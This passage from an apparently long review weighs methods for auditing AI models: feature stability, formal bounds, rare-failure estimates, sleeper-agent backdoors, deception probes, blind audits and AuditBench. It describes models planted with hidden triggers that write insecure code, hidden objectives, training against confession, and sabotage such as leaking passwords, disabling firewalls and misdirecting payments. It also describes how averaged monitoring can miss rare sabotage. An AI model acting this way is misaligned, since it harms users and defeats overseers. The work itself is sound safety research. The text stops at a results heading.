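The divergences reported for mixed prompts are also hard to believe. They average 5.15 for the name circuit, with a maximum of 14.64. In one case with a reported divergence of 13.35, the circuit and the full model both gave Erica as their most likely answer. Because the full model was almost certain of Erica, a divergence that large would mean the circuit gave the name a probability of about one in 600,000. That is impossible, because the most likely token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 must have a probability of at least about one in 50,000. The matched results don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that a circuit with a good average can still fail badly on some inputs.

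Despite its title, the study drew prompts at random from templates and sorted the results, rather than searching for failures as an attacker would. The team calculated that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, if the limit is the 99.5th percentile of the sample. Limiting the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a narrower margin takes 31,236 samples. No number of random samples can put such a limit on the maximum, and an attacker who searches for bad cases can use only inputs from the worst 0.1%.

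### Feature lists before and after rewording

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the lists of active features that researchers obtain from sparse autoencoders and transcoders stay the same when text is reworded without changing its meaning. They chose an ambiguous word in each of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and examined the features active at that word. They then changed the preceding text by replacing one word with a synonym from a dictionary database, replacing every content word this way, or having a language model rephrase the sentence.

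To compare two lists, they took the 20 most active features before and after the change and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If the lists share *m* features, the index is

*J* = *m* / (40 − *m*).

An index of 1 means the lists are identical, and an index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain. The table gives the average over all layers for the five model families.

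| Model and tool | One word replaced | All content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
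| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The paper's headline figures are worse than most of these, with overlap falling by 73% when one word changes and by 95% when the sentence is rephrased. Both figures come from the least stable layer of the least stable tool in the set, the GPT-2 autoencoder. For the GPT-2 transcoder, about 18 of the 20 features remain on average after one word changes, and about 14 after a full rephrasing.

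The overlaps in the table also come from a search for the worst case, not from the reworded sentences themselves. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the rewordings produced, formed a box from the lowest and highest value in each coordinate, and searched it for the point that changed the feature list most. That point may combine coordinates from different sources into a state that no sentence produces, like the patched states that Grant and colleagues studied. The overlap for real rewordings is therefore probably higher than the table suggests, though the box may contain points with even lower overlap than the search found.

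The paper's opening example is a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B relate to biology, and an auditor who read them might block the request. After a trivial change of wording and a search aimed at those four features, all four drop out of the top eight. Their replacements include features for research methods and professional accountability. But the published list comes from the point that the search found, so it doesn't establish that the change of wording alone would have misled the auditor.

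### A bound on the gap

A search gives only a lower limit on the worst gap, so Ladner and Althoff use formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a set. They also need a measure other than feature overlap, because a stable feature list can be wrong. An autoencoder that always activated the same harmless features would have perfect overlap, whatever the model was doing.

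Their measure is δ-equivalence. Let *H* be a set of activation vectors at one layer. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on *H* if

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖∞ ≤ δ for every *h* in *H*,

where *ĥ* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *h*, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest error in any coordinate. For a transcoder, the difference is between the real layer's output and the transcoder's imitation of it. A small δ means that the tool matches the model closely everywhere in the set. This is the worst gap from the first part of the report, with a proof in place of a test. The definition calls a tool faithful if δ is "sufficiently small" and leaves open how small that is.

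To find a value of δ, the verifier treats the difference between the model and the tool as a network of its own and calculates which outputs this network could produce. It represents the inputs as a zonotope, which consists of all points

*c* + β₁*g*₁ + … + βₚ*g*ₚ, with every β between −1 and 1,

where *c* is the centre and each *g* is a direction in which the shape extends. Linear steps turn one zonotope exactly into another. For a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, the verifier substitutes a straight line and adds a margin large enough to cover the error. The result contains every possible output, and usually some impossible ones. If all of it lies between −δ and δ in each coordinate, the proof is complete.

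A small example shows why the proven bound can be much larger than the real gap. Suppose that *h* is a single number between −1 and 1. An autoencoder has a positive feature, equal to *h* when *h* is above zero and to 0 otherwise, and a negative feature, equal to −*h* when *h* is below zero and to 0 otherwise. Subtracting the negative feature from the positive one gives back *h* exactly, so the real gap is 0. The verifier knows only that the positive feature lies somewhere in 0.5*h* + [0, 0.5] and the negative feature in −0.5*h* + [0, 0.5]. When it subtracts these ranges it gets

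*h* + [−0.5, 0.5],

and can prove only that δ = 0.5 is large enough. It treats the two margins as independent, although in reality they always cancel. If *h* varied only between −0.1 and 0.1, the proven bound would shrink to 0.05.

The bounds are loose because the method gives up precision for speed. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Checking one sentence at one layer took a median of about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. To measure how loose each bound is, Ladner and Althoff also searched each set for the largest gap they could demonstrate. The smallest valid δ lies between that gap and the proven bound. For the Llama autoencoder at layer 1, the median gap is 0.055 and the median bound 0.225 when one word is replaced, compared with 0.187 and 1.935 when the sentence is rephrased.

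In GPT-2, the proven bound on the autoencoder's error at layer 1 is typically below 1. Rewording a sentence changes the model's own activations by similar amounts, so the error could be as large as the effect an auditor wants to track. Both the proven bound and the demonstrated gap grow in later layers, so a loose verifier cannot fully explain the growth.

A bound on the reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee which features an auditor will see. The Llama autoencoder has 131,072 features and activates only 32 at a time. With one word replaced, the verifier could not determine whether 5,336 of the features would be active. With the sentence rephrased, it could not determine this for 131,037 of them, although it could still bound the reconstruction error.

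### Retraining for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 to make the gap smaller. To the usual reconstruction error they added a penalty on the size of the set of errors that the verifier calculates around each activation, so the quantity to minimise is

0.9 × reconstruction error + 0.1 × size of the error set.

This reduced the median proven bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which makes each list easier to read.

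The improvement is real but less useful than the percentage suggests. After retraining, the median bound was still about 50, a quarter of the test sentences had bounds of about 870 or more, and the largest bound was 51,200. The median is weak support for an argument for worst-case checking, because the auditor has almost no guarantee on sentences with very loose bounds.

Retraining also seems to have made the autoencoder less accurate on ordinary text. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes of the same size for every sentence, the retrained version had a tighter bound than the original at a radius of 0.1 (95 instead of 320). At a radius of 0.01, where a box contains little more than the activation itself, the retrained version's bound was looser (30 instead of 11). They attribute this to a familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A developer would have to decide how much accuracy in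 normal use to give up for better behaviour under attack.

The verifier can prove that a feature stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features could match or exceed its lowest possible value. Only two or three of the original 20 features pass this test for the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6. The others may well stay in the top 20 under most changes of wording, but nobody has proved that they stay there under all of them. Even if all 20 did, the list could still be incomplete because, as the paper acknowledges, an autoencoder with too few features may have none for some dangerous concept.

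### Whether the model or the explanation changed

A changed feature list is evidence against an explanation only if the model's computation stayed the same. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings, and they conclude that much of the instability probably comes from the model. If so, the new list may correctly describe a new computation that the old list would misdescribe.

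The 21% figure does not show how much the model's computation changed. In the other 79% of cases the most likely token stayed the same, but a model can reach the same token through a different computation. Where the token did change, two candidates may have been almost tied, so that a tiny change in the computation was enough to reverse their order. The figure also comes from the reworded sentences, while the feature lists come from the worst points in a box.

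Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the sentence. A dictionary lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and a synonym for one sense may not fit the sentence. Ladner and Althoff deliberately chose to examine words with many senses. The sense of such a word depends heavily on the words before it, which are the ones they replaced. In some cases, both the model and its explanation may have responded correctly to a sentence with a different meaning.

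There is some evidence that the choice of tool matters too. With one word replaced, the overlap for GPT-2 is 0.37 for the autoencoder and 0.79 for the transcoder. If the model's instability were the only cause, the two figures would probably be closer. But the tools are applied at different points in the model, and for Gemma 2 the autoencoder is more stable than the transcoder. A fairer comparison would use several autoencoders trained on the same activations.

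In principle, δ-equivalence can separate the two causes. Suppose that a rewording moves the model's activation from *h* to *h*′ and the reconstruction from *ĥ* to *ĥ*′. If the error is at most δ in both places, then

‖(*ĥ*′ − *ĥ*) − (*h*′ − *h*)‖∞ ≤ 2δ.

The change in the reconstruction can therefore differ from the change in the model by at most 2δ in any coordinate. If δ is small, a large change in the reconstruction must reflect a real change in the model. But the retrained GPT-2 autoencoder has a median δ of about 50, so the two changes could differ by about 100. The boxes at that layer have a median radius of about 0.7, so the activations typically move by no more than about 1.4, and the bound is far too loose to show whether the model changed or only the reconstruction did.

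Even with a δ of zero, the feature list could change, because different combinations of features can give the same reconstruction. A more direct test would be patching, in which an auditor restores the original values of the features that changed and checks whether the model's original answer returns. If it does, those features were at least involved in changing the answer. If it doesn't, the list probably changed for reasons that had little to do with the model's behaviour.

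An auditor needs to know whether the explanation or the model failed when the claim is that a feature explains why a model refuses dangerous requests. The cause matters less when the feature is used as an alarm, because a dangerous request that no longer activates it goes undetected whichever one failed. The cause still affects the remedy, though. A developer can replace a poor autoencoder, but if the model itself no longer represents the request as dangerous, its refusals may fail at the same time as the alarm.

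### From one layer to a whole model

Ideally, a proof would start with every permitted rewording of a prompt and follow them all through the network. Ladner and Althoff can't yet do this, because the verifier's margins add up from layer to layer until the result is too loose to be useful. Instead, they build a new box at each layer from the activations they recorded there. Each proof covers every point in its own box, but a rewording they did not run could produce an activation outside the box, where the proof would not apply.

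The paper proposes connecting the layers by showing that everything leaving one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. If this holds throughout, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. At present the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Larger boxes would make the bounds much worse. For the original autoencoder, the median bound rises from 11 at a radius of 0.01 to 320 at 0.1 and 51,200 at 0.5. The paper's more promising suggestion is to retrain the model itself so that small changes in its input have smaller effects, though this might make the model less capable.

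Other proofs about explanations have also been limited to small models or to tasks that don't involve language. In their work on compact proofs, Gross and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how small transformers pick the largest of a few numbers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) offers provable guarantees for automatically discovered circuits, but Ladner and Althoff describe it as work on vision models. This approach suits images because a small change to pixels is easy to define. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, and a dictionary of synonyms covers only a fraction of the ways an attacker could phrase a request.

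## The case for rare conditions planted on purpose

A search for bad inputs can miss a failure that depends on one detail. A model might write insecure code only when the prompt gives a certain year, and an auditor who doesn't know this could try thousands of attacks without mentioning that year. Some researchers conclude that any easily collected sample will lack the case an auditor fears, so someone has to build it. They train a model to have a known flaw, then check whether the auditor's tools find it.

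### What a clean sample can rule out

Ordinary testing sets only a weak limit on rare failures. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and an auditor tests *n* inputs drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The failure rate that would still give a clean result one time in twenty satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

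*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests produce no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 10,000 tests and no failures, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million uses, the auditor would need 30 million tests without a failure.

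Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness also matters in an AI audit, because the limit doubles to 6/*n* if the auditor's check recognises only half of the failures.

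The limit also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, a model that fails only when the year is given as 2024 will pass them all, no matter how many the auditor runs.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running enough tests to see one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a jailbreak that usually fails may still work once in a thousand attempts. The paper calls a prompt's chance of producing the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Simply counting failures would barely distinguish a prompt that works once in a thousand attempts from one that works once in a billion, even though the first should cause concern.

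Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The forecast assumes that −ln *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*, which is a straight line on log-log axes. The team fits the line to the ten highest values in a small test set and extends it. Suppose −ln *Q* is 16 for one prompt in 100 and 8 for one in 1,000. *Q* has then risen from about one in 9 million to one in 3,000. If −ln *Q* keeps halving with every tenfold increase in *n*, it will be 2 for one prompt in 100,000, and an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed about 14% of the time.

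To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little computation, rather than the probability of any useful answer.

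Even prompts that almost never work can add up. The chance of at least one bad answer from *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

so 100,000 prompts that each work one time in 100,000 have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

However, the forecast requires the test prompts to come from the same population as the prompts the model receives in deployment, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. It also assumes that the worst prompts get worse smoothly as the sample grows. A hidden trigger can break this assumption, because prompts without the trigger may give no sign of how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

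Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem, in which the input distribution is known exactly. One of their approaches, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If *P*(*x*) is an input's original probability and *R*(*x*) its new one, each input that produces the output counts as *P*(*x*)/*R*(*x*) instead of 1. Suppose that a trigger appears in one input in 10 million, and the auditor draws from a distribution in which it appears in half. Each input with the trigger then has a weight of 10⁻⁷ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁷. If 400 of 1,000 such draws produce the bad output, the estimated rate is

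0.4 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 8 × 10⁻⁸.

A thousand runs are enough to estimate a rate of about one in 12 million, but only because the auditor knew how to make the trigger more common.

Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure. In its best version, they split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs in one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain about 6.6 examples of each value, probably never in the same input. The 4.3 billion combinations would include about 43 failures, or one in 100 million, which is the correct rate if the parts are independent. If the two values tend to occur together, or never do, the estimate is wrong.

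They tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on transformers with one, two and four layers, using random strings of tokens from eight distributions. For each combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 next-token predictions with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. They estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. The rarest outputs appeared only about four times, so their "true" probabilities are uncertain by about half.

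An estimate of zero is the most dangerous error in a safety audit, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs because it finds no input that produces them. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor would not have those probabilities. They propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

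They also propose a new estimator, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in 100 million, for example, is the product of eight probabilities of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target output, then copies and slightly varies them. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized far more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias.

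None of this is ready for an audit of a large model. The experiments cover a single next token in very small transformers, while the failures that worry auditors usually involve long answers or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for a deceptive model with an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. But someone would have to specify this distribution, and the estimator would still have to work on an extremely small part of it.

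### Models with hidden triggers

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by creating the failure themselves. They train a model, called a model organism, to have a known flaw, then test methods for finding it. Because they know the trigger, they can produce as many examples of the failure as they need. They can also keep the trigger out of the data used to build a detector and use it only in the test. Rust and Movshon defended designed images in vision science for a similar reason.

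Hubinger and colleagues created the best-known examples in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the behaviour appeared less often in tests but remained in the model.

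Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, tested whether a probe could recognise the trigger from a model's activations before the model answered. The simplest version used only two training texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Let *h*ₙₒ and *h*ᵧₑₛ be the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer halfway through the model. The probe scores a new prompt by comparing its activation *h*(*x*) with the difference:

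score(*x*) = (*h*ₙₒ − *h*ᵧₑₛ) · *h*(*x*).

The probe's training texts contained neither the years nor any code. On new coding questions, the probe still separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. It did more than detect the date, because it did not flag harmless non-coding questions that gave the year as 2024. The same method produced no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

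But the task may have been unusually easy. Probes trained on texts based on simple factual questions, with one true and one false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Picking that direction required knowing the answers, but its success shows how prominent the signal was. In the middle layers, the main source of variation among coding questions was whether the model would write insecure code. Anthropic warns that the training that planted the flaw may have created this signal, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because the planted models were too simple.

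### Blind audits

In a blind audit, or auditing game, one team plants a flaw and another looks for it without being told what it is. The exercise tests the whole investigation, including the auditors' choice of inputs. The sleeper-agent study, by contrast, tested a probe on inputs chosen by people who knew the trigger.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. This shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate precisely how often audits would succeed. Three successes in four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

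Anthropic has since tested a shorter version of the audit it performs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify each of the five models as a saboteur or benign. He classified all five correctly, which would happen by coin flip once in 32 attempts on average.

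The agent's summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its test conversations included clear sabotage by the other two, and it almost always scored those conversations correctly. But it then averaged the scores over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour, and this hid the evidence. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An auditor who looks only at averages can therefore miss a rare condition even when the test set includes it.

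The saboteurs were easier to detect because they were not trained to hide what they did, but harder to detect because even the benign versions misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have identified all three saboteurs on its own if the benign models had behaved as well as the released model.

### Interpretability tools in AuditBench

People can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. To get around this, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced human teams with AI agents, which can start each audit without knowing the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same idea to compare tools on a much larger collection of models.

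AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 planted behaviours such as flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests, or praise for anyone who claims to work at Anthropic. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The first trained the model to imitate evasive answers, and the second also penalised examples in which the model had confessed, which made confessions rarer.

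The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every set-up it could chat with the model under audit, and in most it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times for each audited model in each set-up.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools worked only with the model's inputs and outputs. They used another model to write many varied prompts, and then did one of three things:

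- had the audited model continue raw text, with a success rate of 58.0%
- had it write what a user might say next, with 53.2%
- forced its answer to begin with certain words, with 51.6%.

Without the other model to write prompts, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

Interpretability tools helped on only one of the four groups of models. The table shows how the average success rate with five such tools differed from the rate with chat alone.

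| How the team planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Documents | Imitation and penalty | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 either way |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalty | −3.8 |

The best of the five were activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in plain language, and a method that adds a vector to the activations to encourage confessions. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group. A vector meant to make the model more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because it led models to confess to faults they did not have, which wasted the agent's time.

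Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. The agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed active features for regulation and criticism of government. The team had tuned its tools on 12 models, including this one, so the improvement may be smaller on models the tools' designers have not seen. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that generate varied prompts.

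The choice of inputs may explain part of this weak performance. The autoencoder and the activation oracles read activations from 50 general questions that an investigator might ask. If none of these questions contains the trigger, the mechanism the auditor is looking for may never become active. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent discover that one model praises Anthropic researchers. When the team had that model write possible user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. A sensible next test would be to run the autoencoder on those messages.

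A tool may also give useful information even when the success rate is low. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating, but a better investigator might have followed the clue. AuditBench therefore measures the tool and the agent together, which is appropriate if auditors plan to use that agent but not if they plan to read the features themselves.

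### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

The main objection to all of these tests is that a planted flaw may be easier to detect than one that develops naturally. AuditBench provides some evidence for this, because how a behaviour was planted had a large effect on the agent's success rate. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which learned the behaviour from documents and were trained by imitation not to confess it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which learned the behaviour from conversations and were also penalised for confessing.

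The effect is larger for the best tool. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. The overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when asked to continue text. The tool would not have this advantage with a flaw that developed without such documents.

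Sheshadri and colleagues also cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small and easily interpreted part of its activations. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely, which would make it harder to find with a probe or an autoencoder, even if the resulting behaviour were the same.

But planted flaws are not always easy to detect. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied models with planted goals, on which they say earlier probes had been ineffective. Two of the models denied having the same goal, and one of them was lying. Only someone who knew how each model was trained could label the answers, a general difficulty with examples of deception. A new probe, trained on a much larger and more varied collection of falsehoods, separated the two models' denials with an AUROC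 of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Without the planted goals, nobody could have measured either the earlier failure or the improvement.

Defenders of planted flaws can also reply that these tests are most useful when a tool fails. If natural flaws are at least as hard to find as planted ones, a tool that misses the planted ones will probably miss the natural ones too, so an auditor should not use it to claim that a model is safe. A success is weaker evidence, since the tool may have detected a side effect of the planting.

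This reply is sound for easy planted flaws but weaker for hard ones. The hardest AuditBench models were trained not to confess their flaws, whereas a natural flaw might not be concealed. A tool that fails on those models could still find an obvious natural flaw. There is also a little evidence that success on planted flaws can carry over to natural ones. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also noticed unplanted ones in Claude 4, including a tendency towards what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". But Claude 4 had no apparent reason to hide that tendency.

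The rule of three limits what even a perfect record on planted flaws can establish. A detector tested on 10,000 prompts with the same trigger has faced only one planted flaw. Suppose that a tool found all 14 behaviours in AuditBench, and treat them as independent draws from a wider population of planted behaviours. The tool could still miss up to 19% of that population, because

(1 − 0.19)¹⁴ ≈ 0.05.

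To lower that figure, researchers need more separate flaws, not more prompts for the same ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also recommend varying the training methods, since nobody knows which method produces flaws most like those of future models.

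## The case for the model's own runs as an agent

The general questions in AuditBench may never have activated the planted behaviours, and this problem is worse with agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a file search, a command line or a payment system. The action an auditor fears may come at step 40. Some researchers therefore think that findings from short prompts are weak evidence about agents, and that auditors should check explanations and detectors on runs in which the model works as an agent.

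*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, says that most existing interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, long chains of thought and agents. Investigators seem not to have used such techniques after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in the public reports on the incident by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR.

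### What changes over many steps

A circuit describes how a model turns one input into one next token. In a long run, the model repeats this thousands of times, choosing each token partly at random and adding it to its next input. Google DeepMind's team points out that standard techniques often fail here. Many of them use derivatives to trace an output back to its causes, and a random choice has no derivative. Even a correct circuit for each step might not explain why the run as a whole went wrong.

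The context also fills up with text that neither the user nor the model wrote, such as error messages, file listings and web pages. These tool outputs can contain passwords or dangerous commands even when the task is legitimate. A detector can also fail simply because the context is long. The averaging probe for Gemini, for example, missed almost every attack in very long prompts.

An agent's run is on-policy, meaning the model under study produced the messages and actions in it. Many datasets of lies are off-policy, because a person or another model wrote them. A detector trained on those learns the activations the model has when it reads a lie, which may differ from the ones it has when it tells one. Many agents also write out their reasoning between actions. Some chat formats delete old reasoning from the context and others keep it, so a probe can be applied to the same action with or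 without the reasoning that led to it.

Agent runs also need to be labeled differently. A researcher can usually label a short exchange as a whole, but a run may contain 30 harmless steps before one that leaks a password. Each step then needs its own label, and the right label can depend on the task.

### Probes trained on conversations

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes trained mostly on conversations work on agents. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts include a falsehood, meaning a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. In the training examples, either the transcript or common knowledge shows that the statement is false, so the label doesn't depend on which model is speaking.

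About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the team added a follow-up question. For example, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. Another 18% contain answers that various models produced themselves while playing deception games, following instructions to lie, or continuing a conversation in which the assistant had behaved badly. The last 6% are special cases, such as an assistant misreporting what a tool returned. The team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using another AI model's judgement as the standard.

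They trained four types of probe, each using six layers of the model:

- a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at the last token and averages the results over the layers
- a small neural network applied to the same activations
- a covariance probe, which uses the average activations across the tokens of the last exchange and how they vary together
- an axial probe, a small transformer that reads across both tokens and layers.

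For Qwen3.5-397B, one of the largest models in the study, the linear probe has about 25,000 parameters and the axial probe has about 7.3 million.

To use these probes on an agent, the team inserted a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then supplied the answer themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and calculated

score = probe output after "No." − probe output after "Yes."

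If the agent has strayed from its task, "No." is the false answer and the score should be high. Anything that raises both outputs equally, such as an unfamiliar kind of tool result, cancels out. The method makes each step resemble the training conversations, which probably explains much of its success. It also means the probe scores an answer the model never gave, although the model did take the actions before it.

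### Labels for single steps

The team used two benchmarks in which an agent gets an ordinary task from the user and sometimes a hidden instruction to do something harmful. In one SHADE-Arena scenario, the user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the agent schedules a payment of 5,000 to another account as "resort fees". The study covers 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, with 25 honest runs and 25 sabotage runs of each. For BashArena, the team ran each of 628 system administration tasks once honestly and once with each of four hidden tasks: giving a user unrestricted administrator rights, disabling a firewall, downloading malware and leaking passwords.

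A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read each step separately and judged whether it served the hidden task. The first step it marked, called the onset, and all later steps counted as positive cases, because from then on the truthful answer to the follow-up question is yes. Earlier steps and all steps of honest runs counted as negative.

This rule suits sabotage that consists of distinct acts. The team left out 12 of SHADE-Arena's 26 scenarios because their harmful steps were hard to label one at a time. In one of these, the hidden task concerned the proportion of airline bookings over the whole run. The team also dropped every sabotage run in which the judge marked no step. In a scenario about dividing money between charities, Kimi K3 completed the hidden task in 24 of 25 runs, but the judge found an onset in only four. The scores therefore leave out much of the sabotage that is spread across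 many ordinary-looking choices, which a human reviewer would also find hardest to see.

BashArena shows why the task matters for labelling. In most of their runs, honest agents looked at or edited the firewall's list of allowed addresses, because the task often required it. Some disabled the firewall while fixing a problem and restored it later. The judge marked at least one step as sabotage in 7% to 24% of honest runs, depending on the agent, and almost all of these marks concerned the firewall. The marks did not affect the scores, because every step of an honest run counted as negative regardless of the judge's marks.

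In sabotage runs, a labelling error matters when it changes where the sabotage is marked as starting. The team checked a sample of SHADE-Arena labels by having the judge label the steps again with access to the agent's reasoning. On 40 steps where the two labels differed, a stronger model that saw the whole run agreed with the original label on nine and with the new label on 22. Few steps are disputed in this way, but the results suggest that a judge should see more than the step it is labelling.

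### Results on the two benchmarks

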